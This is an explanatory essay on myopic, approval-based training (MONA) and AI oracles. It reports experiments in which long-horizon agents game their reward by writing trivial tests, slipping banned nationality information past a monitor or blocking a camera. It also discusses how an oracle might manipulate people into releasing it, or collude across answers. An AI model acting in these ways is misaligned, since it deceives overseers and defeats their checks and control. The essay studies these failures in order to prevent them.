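
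The guarantee is weak for long tasks. When γ is 0.99, the loss can be up to 198 times the overseer's largest error. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the guarantee is useless if the overseer is off by 1 point. To ensure that the agent loses no more than 10 points, the overseer would have to judge every state to within about 0.05 points.

Small errors can cause losses this large. Suppose a project loses 1.9 a step while it stays open, and closing it loses nothing. The best possible total is 0 whether the project is open or closed, since the agent can always close it. The overseer slightly favours open projects, valuing an open one at +1 and a closed one at −1. With γ at 0.99, the agent scores staying open at −1.9 + 0.99 = −0.91 and closing at −0.99, so it keeps the project open at every step. The discounted loss is 190, although each of the overseer's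 values is off by only 1.

This happens only because the overseer makes the same mistake every time. If the errors varied at random, the agent would soon close the project and the losses would stop. And if the best action is always better than the alternatives by more than 2γe, as it was in the choice between 5 and 20, the errors cause no loss. So the bound greatly overstates the losses from an overseer whose judgement is noisy but unbiased. It is more realistic for people who consistently favour certain kinds of plan, as many do with projects they have already spent money on.

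### Letting the agent plan part of the way

Developers can rely less on the overseer by giving the agent a slightly longer horizon. In what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, the agent maximises the rewards within a window of M steps plus the overseer's approval at its end. The shortest window gives MONA, and a window that covers the whole episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

If the agent plans accurately within the window, each extra step multiplies the upper limit on its loss by the discount factor γ. Halving that limit takes seven extra steps when γ is 0.9 and 69 when γ is 0.99. A longer window also leaves room for reward hacks that take more steps.

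The cut-off is also imperfect, because rewards just outside the agent's current window can still affect its choice indirectly. An agent choosing its first action has to allow for how it will act at the second step, when its window will have moved one step further on. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than optimising directly for those rewards, but say the effects are hard to predict.

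Step size also matters, because MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. The MONA paper recommends making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within it. For a highly capable agent, that step might be very small.

### What does the agent have an incentive to influence?

MONA's safety argument is about which parts of the world an agent has an incentive to control. Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decision and the rewards used to evaluate it, with arrows running from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in such a diagram, the agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to one of those rewards.

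In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the episode. Each state produces a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all the states. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The action can affect these through the state it immediately produces, but not through any later state. The theorem therefore implies that a MONA agent has an incentive to control that immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or later rewards.

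The agent can still gain by influencing the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that a useless action will turn out well. The proof also assumes that approval does not depend on what happens later. If the overseer looks at the results before giving approval, the diagram needs arrows from later states to the approval, and the incentive to control those states returns.

### Six ways to form an approval

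Approval can come from a hand-written rule, a model trained on human ratings or an AI system that checks each step against written principles. Because the overseer gives approval during training, the process can be slow and expensive, and might even involve a research project. Farquhar and colleagues say the most important factor for safety is how much the approval depends on the outcomes the agent achieves. They list six possibilities, from safest to least safe.

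| How the overseer forms the approval | What happens to the agent's plans |
|---|---|
| Predict how the overseer would finish the task after this action | The agent learns only actions that would help the overseer do the job |
| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent can learn plans that the overseer understands but could not carry out |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The agent can learn plans that only the predictor understands, including some the overseer would object to |
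| Finish the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and score the result | The agent may learn to nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack |
| Let the agent finish the task in a simulator and score the result | The agent can learn any reward hack that works in the simulator |
| Let the agent finish the task in reality and assign credit as usual | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

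Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers will often do best to predict how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing and executing it. Working by the book in the earlier example matches the stricter first row. An overseer in the second row could have approved the preparation after seeing what the agent might do with it.

Stronger predictors can lead the overseer to reward behaviour it wants to prevent. Suppose an agent has to rewrite loan applications without revealing the applicants' nationality, but hides a hint about it that will help with a later decision. Traders in a prediction market may spot the hint and correctly predict a high score, which leads the overseer to reward the agent for revealing what it was supposed to remove. Playing out the rest of the task can fail in a similar way even if the agent does not take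 the remaining steps itself, as Farquhar and colleagues found when a fixed copy of a model made the loan decisions.

The safer kinds of approval must also contain enough information to train a useful agent. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced ideal approval with learned approval in a small grid world where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. The reward was the difference between two simple classifiers' predictions, one of intended behaviour and one of cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

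That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might have led to better work or more cheating. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that a weak approval signal can look safe without being very useful, but not how well a good one would do.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

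In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training gives up a lot of performance for no clear gain in safety. Rohin Shah, later the senior author on the MONA paper, disagreed in the comments.

Ngo's main practical objection was that approval requires the overseer to predict the results of an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only need to recognise a good outcome, and the algorithm works out which actions led to it. If an agent sends an email, for example, they can wait for the reply before judging the email. An overseer giving approval has to judge it before any reply arrives. Ngo concluded that the overseer would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin.

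Shah answered that someone has to make the prediction anyway, since nobody can wait a hundred years to reward a single action. He preferred the overseer to do it, perhaps with the agent's help, because people can't yet trust an agent to choose actions by what they consider good. Ngo had already accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must rely partly on prediction. But he expected most training to take place in simulation, where waiting for results is easy, and thought that the important consequences of many actions would appear within minutes. Shah agreed that approval would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly.

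Ngo also argued that any approval signal good enough to train a competitive agent is a value function in disguise. Take any approval function M, and define a reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in s′)

A long-horizon agent trained on the reward R would end up valuing every action at exactly its approval, M. With no discounting, if an action has an approval of 20 and the best action after it has an approval of 18, the reward R for the first action is 2. The long-horizon agent adds the 18 still to come and gets 20, the action's approval. Both kinds of training therefore favour the same behaviour, and Ngo saw no reason why myopic training should produce an agent that thinks less about the future.

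Shah accepted that the conversion works, at least where there are few actions to choose from, and agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic cognition in a generally intelligent system. But he argued that a long-horizon agent trained on converted human approval would have no incentive to cause a catastrophe either. The conversion would only make the agent work out again which actions deserved credit, which the overseer had already decided. This seems right, so Ngo's equation shows that the safety comes from how people produce the approval numbers and that a discount factor of zero is not enough by itself, rather than that approval is as dangerous as ordinary reward.

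Shah argued that it is safer for people to give approval than reward. A small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous strategy score highest, whereas a small mistake in approval rarely does. His example was a boat-racing agent that learned to go round in circles, which no human approving its actions would have encouraged. Shah accepted that a person giving rewards would probably have prevented this too, but thought that people are better at giving approval. Ngo argued that a careful overseer can notice bad behaviour equally well under either kind of training. On harder tasks, where nobody knows the best actions beforehand, he expected overseers to predict the outcome and base their approval on how good it seemed, in which case they might as well judge the real outcome.

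Shah thought people rely much more on habits and rules. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, for example, without first calculating the consequences. Both came to see their main disagreement as whether people can give useful approval without estimating how good the consequences will be. Ngo granted that approval is the more natural kind of feedback when people already know what they want an agent to do. Shah granted that an overseer training an agent more intelligent than itself would probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation by strengthening the overseer with AI help, through methods such as amplification and debate.

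The remaining dispute was about manipulation. Shah had suggested that the overseer could watch a sequence of actions and then approve or disapprove of each one. Ngo objected that this would bring back the problem myopia was supposed to solve. If the actions together deceive the overseer into thinking that the final state is wonderful, the overseer will approve of all of them. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over N actions should not let the agent take N actions before judging them. Ngo called delayed approval "semi-myopia" and accepted that it would recover some of the lost performance but increase exposure to manipulation. He also edited his post, which had at first confused judging an action after seeing its results with reinforcing it through rewards given later.

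Ngo suspected that an overseer could be manipulated just by predicting what an agent would do. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest in detail, and the predicted propaganda persuades the overseer. He argued that an overseer who could not predict in that much detail would be safe from this but could not train an agent to build a rocket, because that requires choosing particular nuts and bolts months ahead.

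The rocket comparison is only partly convincing. An engineer can approve a bolt because it meets known rules about loads and materials, without foreseeing the whole project. This is the kind of judgement Shah had in mind. But it works because people have built rockets before, and the rules would be less helpful to an agent working on a radically new design.

### Move 37

The standard example of a good action that an overseer would not approve comes from the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game, people understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Ngo argued that AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had needed to understand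 the merits of each move.

Suppose, for illustration, that Move 37 gave AlphaGo a 60% chance of winning and the best conventional move gave it 55%, but expert overseers estimated 45% and 55%. An agent trained on their approval would play the conventional move and would not discover that the experts had misjudged Move 37. It might still beat each of them, because it would consistently pick the move they would choose at their best, while human players get tired and overlook things.

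Planning a few moves ahead might not solve this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. An M-step agent has much the same structure, but AlphaGo Zero's estimates came from the results of games it played against itself, so they could become more accurate than any human's.

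Go is also unusually well suited to training on outcomes. The rules provide a perfect simulator, and winning is exactly what the developers want, so a winning strategy is good even if nobody understands it. Most work has neither advantage. If an agent running a company earns a high reward by a method nobody understands, it may have discovered something valuable or found a flaw in how people measure success. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't count on being able to tell which, or even on noticing that they need to ask.

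Ngo asked how anyone could train an agent to play Go at a superhuman level without judging outcomes. Shah again proposed a stronger overseer. The agent could then surprise any unaided human, as long as the strengthened overseer could have thought of its moves. Human experts came to appreciate AlphaGo's Move 37 only after they had seen the rest of the game. They might have appreciated it sooner if AlphaGo had been able to explain the move when it played it. MONA allows an agent to explain its action before the overseer judges it, but the agent may also learn to use these explanations to talk the overseer into approving bad actions.

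## What have experiments with short-horizon training found?

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on the multi-step cheating it is meant to prevent. They built small environments in which an agent could either do a task as intended or get more reward by cheating, and trained some agents with MONA and others with ordinary reinforcement learning. Two of the three main environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the third was a simple grid world.

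### Writing tests, then code

In the coding environment, the agent worked on short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered difficult cases. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward for this step was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

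Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, using a different random seed each time. The ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, which did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The ordinary and MONA agents clearly differed after about 500 rounds of training. When one problem asked for a list of numbers in order, an ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The length penalty of 0.002 per character slightly favored the cheat, since leaving out the call to the sorting function reduced the penalty by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on programs that always returned the same value.

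This is a clear case of a myopic agent doing the real task better than a long-horizon one, but the starting point was artificial. Gemini had already been trained so much on similar problems that more training would not have improved it, so the researchers' prompt told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They accept that this may have affected what the agents tried during training. The MONA agents were also probably recovering a skill the model already had, which is easier than learning a new one. Without the prompt, the ordinary agents still learned to cheat and the MONA agents still did not, but the MONA agents had nothing new to learn.

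### Deciding on loans

In the loan environment, the agent first had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it after reading only its own summary. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

The researchers invented the applications so that using nationality would increase an agent's reward. The "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that always went by income and expenses would therefore average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the highest average possible without using nationality.

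Over five runs, the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, which was possible only if information about nationality was getting past the monitor. To check, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed the same. So MONA did not reduce performance on the intended task, and the ordinary agents' entire advantage came from information they were not supposed to use.

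The experiment is weaker evidence on whether approval can guide an agent. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent got a higher reward for discussing nationality, but the results hardly changed. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. If so, the results in this environment came almost entirely from the short horizon and very little from the overseer's approval.

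Both tasks lasted only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also tried longer episodes, but the results, reported in an appendix, were inconclusive. Two agents, each with a private limit on what it could pay, bid against each other in a series of auctions. MONA agents learned from one auction at a time, and ordinary agents learned from the whole series. The researchers expected the ordinary agents to collude by taking turns to win at very low prices. They did try this, and earned more when they did, but they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits, which is how the MONA agents bid. The researchers blame the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Training over a long horizon makes agents more capable, or more dangerous, only if it works well enough for them to exploit that horizon.

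### Horizon and approval in a grid world

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a game on a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. There are two boxes, each with a reward of 1. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other in undetected, and then pushing in the first. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so even if the cheat took all 50 steps, the penalty would be only 0.5, less than the reward for the second box.

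The researchers calculated the best policy exactly for each optimisation horizon. To set the approval, they worked out how much reward a policy that pushes in one box and stops would earn from each position. They added random errors of different sizes to these values to imitate a less reliable overseer.

When the overseer's approval was perfect, a fully myopic agent did the task as intended, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval contained errors, myopic agents failed at the task more often. They needed a longer horizon to do well, because actual rewards within that horizon could correct the overseer's mistakes. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task reliably but too short for it to discover blocking the camera.

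Small errors in approval can matter a lot because good and bad moves differ so little. A wasted move usually delays the agent by only one or two steps, which would lower accurate approval by just 0.01 or 0.02, so an error of 0.1 can easily hide the difference. A sufficiently bad overseer can even be worse than none. When the researchers removed approval altogether, agents cheated less than those with very noisy approval, although they needed a longer horizon to finish the task at all.

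In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it cheated. This is reassuring if the cheats people worry about always take much longer than the honest plans, because a developer could then set the horizon between the two. But the developer would have to know how long the shortest cheat takes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody will know this, and they recommend a cautious guess.

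Another experiment tested whether MONA removes the incentive to cheat or only makes agents less likely to discover the cheat. MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour. The published plot shows the best of three runs, but the others followed the same pattern. Because this agent already knew the cheat, the result is the most direct evidence that the short horizon itself changes what training rewards.

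### A cheaper overseer

In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly, which no real overseer would have. Heath tried to relax this assumption in a March 2026 extension by using learned approval. The resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. In those PPO runs, agents given ordinary training ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the training, so this check confirms what the original data contain but is not an independent replication.

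In the new runs, Heath tried several kinds of imperfect approval, with horizons of one and four steps. The runs lasted 768, 1,536 or 3,072 training steps, so even the longest was less than 1/300 as long as the original runs. Heath ran most settings only once, so luck may also account for some of the differences between settings.

None of the agents with learned approval cheated on a large scale, and they usually failed at the task. The lack of cheating would be stronger evidence for learned approval if ordinary agents had learned to cheat in the same short time, but the 91.5% figure comes from the million-step runs. A modern language model would probably also judge moves on a small grid much better than Heath's classifiers did. The 11.9% is best read as a pilot result from one toy environment, not as an estimate of how much performance is lost by using learned approval.

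These experiments are better evidence about the benefits of a short horizon than about how much performance it sacrifices. In every main environment, long-horizon agents could earn more reward by cheating. None of the environments contains an equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37, a good move whose value human experts did not see at first. Frontier agents now work on tasks with hundreds of steps, and some of those tasks may have good plans of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still notice and correct most reward hacking.

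### Why step rewards are not enough

The ordinary agents in these experiments earned rewards for final results and, like the MONA agents, for their tests and summaries, so only the horizon differed.

In the coding task, the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose, ignoring smaller bonuses and penalties, that an easy set of tests and a thorough set are both entirely correct, so each earns 0.1. The agent's program passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones.

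| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests under ordinary training | Credit for the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training strongly favours the easy tests, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. Adding a reward at each step gives the agent more information about what the overseer wants, but if later rewards also count, the agent will learn to satisfy the overseer in whatever way brings the most reward afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of process supervision, which scores a model's individual reasoning steps. They argue that if training still credits earlier steps for later rewards, the model learns to make its process look good while doing whatever leads to a high final score.

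### Steps and outcomes in reasoning models

Most research on process supervision has been about accuracy rather than myopia. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared process supervision with training on final answers, using school-level arithmetic problems. The two methods gave similar final-answer error rates, and final answers took much less work to label. But when models reached the right answer, their reasoning was much more likely to be correct if they had been trained with feedback on their steps, or with a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

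A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for feedback on individual steps, using harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they trained one reward model on people's ratings of each step and another on final answers, then used each to choose the best of many solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for about 78% of the problems, compared with about 72% for the other. The same language model produced all the solutions, and the researchers did not use either reward model to train it further. The result therefore shows that step ratings can produce a better reward model, but not what happens when an agent learns from that model with a short horizon.

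The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained the reasoning of R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, mainly with automatic checks on its final answers. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 lists step-level reward models among the approaches that did not work well enough. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and human labeling would not scale. The system could also exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model took extra resources.

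These are serious objections to any method that needs someone to rate steps, including MONA. But they concern training costs and the quality of the ratings, and DeepSeek's success does not show that a long horizon is necessary. When a model answers a single mathematics question, it produces one response and receives one reward. If the whole response counts as one step, this training is already fully myopic, however long the response is. R1's mathematical training shows how much a system can learn within one very large step when a computer can check the result.

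Myopic and ordinary training differ much more for an agent that takes many turns, such as a coding agent that runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. If the only reward arrives when the job is finished, ordinary training has to divide the credit among all the turns. Developers can score individual turns without human raters by letting a model finish the job several times from each point and counting how often it succeeds. Such scores can make training more efficient, but they depend on outcomes, as did the approval that brought cheating back in the loan task. A coding agent trained on them may therefore learn long-horizon reward hacks even if its training code looks myopic.

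### Next-token prediction as a nearly myopic objective

Before any of this training, a language model learns mainly to predict the next token of existing text. This objective is close to myopic, because the score for each prediction depends only on the actual next token, and the model continues from the real text even when its guess was wrong. Yet this objective produces models that can write a coherent essay, which would be surprising if short horizons were very damaging.

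The exception Carlsmith described is that training also favours work at one token that helps with later ones. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, calculates an internal state at each token and can use these states when it predicts later tokens. Ordinary training also uses errors on later tokens to adjust how the model calculates the earlier states.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much language models benefit from learning to prepare for later tokens. They used myopic training, in which the model can still read its earlier states, but errors on later tokens don't affect how it learns to produce those states. An earlier state might be useful later for two reasons. The model may have computed something specifically for the future, which they call pre-caching, or the computation for the current token may happen to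 be useful again, which they call breadcrumbs. Myopic training removes only pre-caching.

The first experiment used an invented task that requires preparation. A small model reads 64 random numbers. At each position it has to output either the current number or the sum of a complicated function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. The model is too small to calculate the function accurately for ten numbers at once. It can do well by calculating the function for one number at every position and storing the result, which helps only at later positions.

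Models learned this trick under ordinary training but not under myopic training. The ordinary models had an average error between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often they had to report the sum. The myopic models' average error was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would score 1.26. Ordinary models learned to prepare even when the sum came up only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored results were never used.

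The results on real text were very different. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They also trained a version that could not use internal states from earlier tokens. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

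Using earlier tokens reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that improvement. The remaining gap of 0.12 means that, on a typical prediction, the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower than the ordinary model did. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the current token, but it soon became worse.

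Myopic training may reduce performance more in larger models. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. They concluded that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest models. However, these models had already been through ordinary training, which the researchers then continued either myopically or as before. The gap might have been different if they had trained the larger models myopically from the beginning. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

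Frontier models are far larger than 2.8 billion parameters and work with far longer texts, so 0.12 is probably a poor estimate of how much this kind of myopia would worsen their performance. The trend suggests that the effect would be larger. This kind of myopia is also much stricter than MONA's. Wu and colleagues blocked preparation from one token to the next, whereas an agent trained with MONA can prepare freely within a step, which may be an entire program.

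### When next-token training fails to plan

A small average loss could hide a complete failure on the few tokens that require planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to expose such a failure in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). The model is given a shuffled list of links between points labelled with random numbers. The links form a star, with several chains of points running out from a centre. Given the centre and the end of one chain, the model has to write out the path between them.

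The model's only difficult choice is the first point, because after that there is a single link to follow at each stage. The easiest way to find the first point is to trace the arm backwards from the goal before writing anything.

Models trained in the ordinary way did not learn this. In training, their input always included the correct path up to the current point, so they could predict every point after the first by looking up one link. Once they had learned this shortcut, only the first point could train them to trace an arm backwards. That is hard to learn from a single token, because the model's answer improves only once it gets every stage right. If an arm has five links and there are ten plausible operations at each stage, only one of the 10⁵ (100,000) combinations works.

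The models were correct about 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five, no better than picking an arm at random. Both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, failed in this way even when they fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan started a model down the wrong arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end. But even models trained from scratch learned the task when asked for the path in reverse, starting from the goal. A method that hid the correct path during training also worked on some of the easier maps, though in most cases it made the task too hard for the models to learn.

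The model fails because the later tokens are so easy to predict that they teach it nothing about the first. This is not exactly a short horizon, since the training objective covers every token of the path and doesn't give later ones less weight. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens in more natural tasks, though they did not test this. For example, a novelist may need to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, even though readers learn about that past only afterwards. A model that always sees the story so far might learn to write plausible endings without learning to plan for them.

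Later work has made the failure look less fundamental. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a model can solve the task consistently if it reads the whole sequence at once rather than from left to right. In *The Factorization Curse* (2024), models also solve it reliably when trained to predict tokens from many different parts of the sequence instead of always the next one.

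Both of these remedies replace next-token prediction or the usual type of model. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the usual type and found that small changes were enough. One change hid or replaced some of the correct path during training, so that the model could not always look up the next link. Another trained the model to rank the tokens still to come as well as predict the next one. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they break the problem into parts, so that the model can learn to trace two links before it has to trace five. He calls the broader claim against next-token training "unfounded, or at least extremely limited".

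That may go a little too far. Frydenlund used very small models and maps with at most five arms, and most of his fixes worked less well as the maps grew. His results show that the original failure depends on details of the task, which undermines any general argument that next-token predictors cannot plan. They don't show whether similar fixes would be enough for large planning problems.

Developers can also change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later part of the path near the beginning of the answer, as a hint about where the path leads. A model trained with standard next-token prediction can then solve longer versions of the task. Another approach is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) cites earlier work in which this improved the text models generated, mostly in coding.

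The simplest remedy, and probably the most important for frontier systems, is to have the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that models can learn otherwise impossible tasks if the training text includes such steps. A reasoning model could write notes tracing the arm backwards from the goal, then copy out the path in the right order. Each token of the notes would require only a simple look-up. The star maps are therefore good evidence that a nearly myopic objective can fail when a model has to plan without writing anything down, but weak evidence about models that can write out their plans.

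Training on a nearly myopic objective can also lead a model to plan ahead internally. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines how much information a model's internal state, just before it starts to answer, contains about the tokens it will write. In models trained on text generated from an artificial grammar, this state contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, it also contained a good deal of information about distant tokens, whether the models had learned to predict one token at a time or several. This shows that models can learn to look as far ahead as a task requires, even when training scores them one token at a time. It does not show that they give up anything now for a later payoff.

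## How much of a long-horizon agent's work could an oracle do?

An oracle only answers questions, and people make and carry out any plans. Designers of oracles hope to build something close to a model that looks ahead only to improve the answer it is writing. Developers can make an oracle myopic by treating each question as a separate episode, so that its reward depends only on its answer to that question.

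An oracle with a short horizon can still give harmful answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, which would bring the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give such an answer to any question. They propose two designs that remove this incentive but still reward useful answers.

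### Answers that nobody reads, and answers from a list

The simplest precaution would be to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. Nothing it wrote could then affect its reward, but it would have no reason to write anything true. The counterfactual oracle gets round this by making a few answers count:

1. People ask about something that a machine can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
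2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random process then decides whether to hide it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure and give it a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and its episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, compares the answer with the real price and gives the oracle its reward.

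The oracle's reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S is a scoring rule. One suitable rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 has an expected penalty of 25 and an answer of 10 has an expected penalty of 50. The oracle does best by giving the average value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. It can answer at any length, and people can ask it several questions at once by adding up the scores.

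Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody read the prediction, the profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When investors and customers read it, they reacted, and the profit became 70% of its usual value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise make 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from the predictions that nobody read, and its error on those fell to zero.

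The network remained inaccurate on the predictions that people read. Even if it predicted every unread profit perfectly, the real profit would be 30% higher than predicted whenever people read the prediction, a typical error of about 4.4 for these companies. If the network had learned from the predictions people read, it could have been exactly right. For the company that would otherwise make 6, it would predict 10.5, and the real profit would be 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5, which is also 10.5. The counterfactual design gives up this accuracy so that the oracle can't earn reward by moving the market.

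The low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. People list answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle picks one. They then act on that answer and reward the oracle based on what happens. For example, the oracle might be given a list of companies and asked to pick the one whose shares will do best next week. Its reward would be 1 if that company comes first, 0 if it comes last and something in between otherwise.

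This design can handle questions whose answers are hard to score. Suppose a funder asks which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If it funds only the one the oracle names, it has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the funder also fund a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the oracle's choice did. The funder's comparison of the two projects can be entirely subjective.

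The low-bandwidth oracle is safe only if it is myopic. If it cared about its total reward over many questions, it could spell out a dangerous message in a series of harmless answers. Two separate oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers) but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they can't check the first half by itself, both rewards depend on what happens after people read the whole message, so both oracles could gain by completing a message that leads to their release. People therefore have to settle each reward before they ask the next question.

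### A year of research, one question at a time

Suppose a laboratory has a year to develop a longer-lasting battery. A long-horizon agent controlling the equipment could plan the whole year, order materials, run tests and change the plan as results came in. A team with a myopic oracle would have to divide this work into questions, some of which suit an oracle much better than others.

| Question | How to score the answer |
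|---|---|
| Can you prove this result about how ions move through the cell? | A computer checks a formal proof, perhaps in seconds |
| How much charge will tomorrow's test cell hold? | An instrument measures it tomorrow |
| Which of these 32 compounds should we test next? | The team tests the oracle's choice and a random one, which takes weeks |
| What should we do this month to succeed by December? | Nobody knows the result until December, so an expert has to guess |

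Formal mathematics is the easiest case, because a proof checker can verify an answer that no person understands. R1's mathematical training used similar automatic checks. Forecasts take longer to score, but developers can train the oracle on past events whose outcomes it has not already seen. Success in either field would show how useful an oracle's answers could be, but not that myopic training is enough to produce them if the model had first learned from long tasks.

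Using an oracle instead of an agent also takes the team longer. Suppose the project involves 1,000 decisions, and a person needs half an hour to read each answer, check it, act on it and write the next question. That takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks. An agent that spends a minute on each decision needs about 17 hours. The difference may not matter much in a battery laboratory, where the cells take months to age either way. In a software project whose tests run in seconds, the person's work would take up almost all the time.

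A low-bandwidth oracle is also limited because it can pick the best compound on the team's list but can't suggest one the team has never considered. If a detailed plan contains 5,000 bits, the team would need 1,000 five-bit answers to get it, and would have to find a way to score each answer before asking for the next. The team would probably find it easier to write the plan itself.

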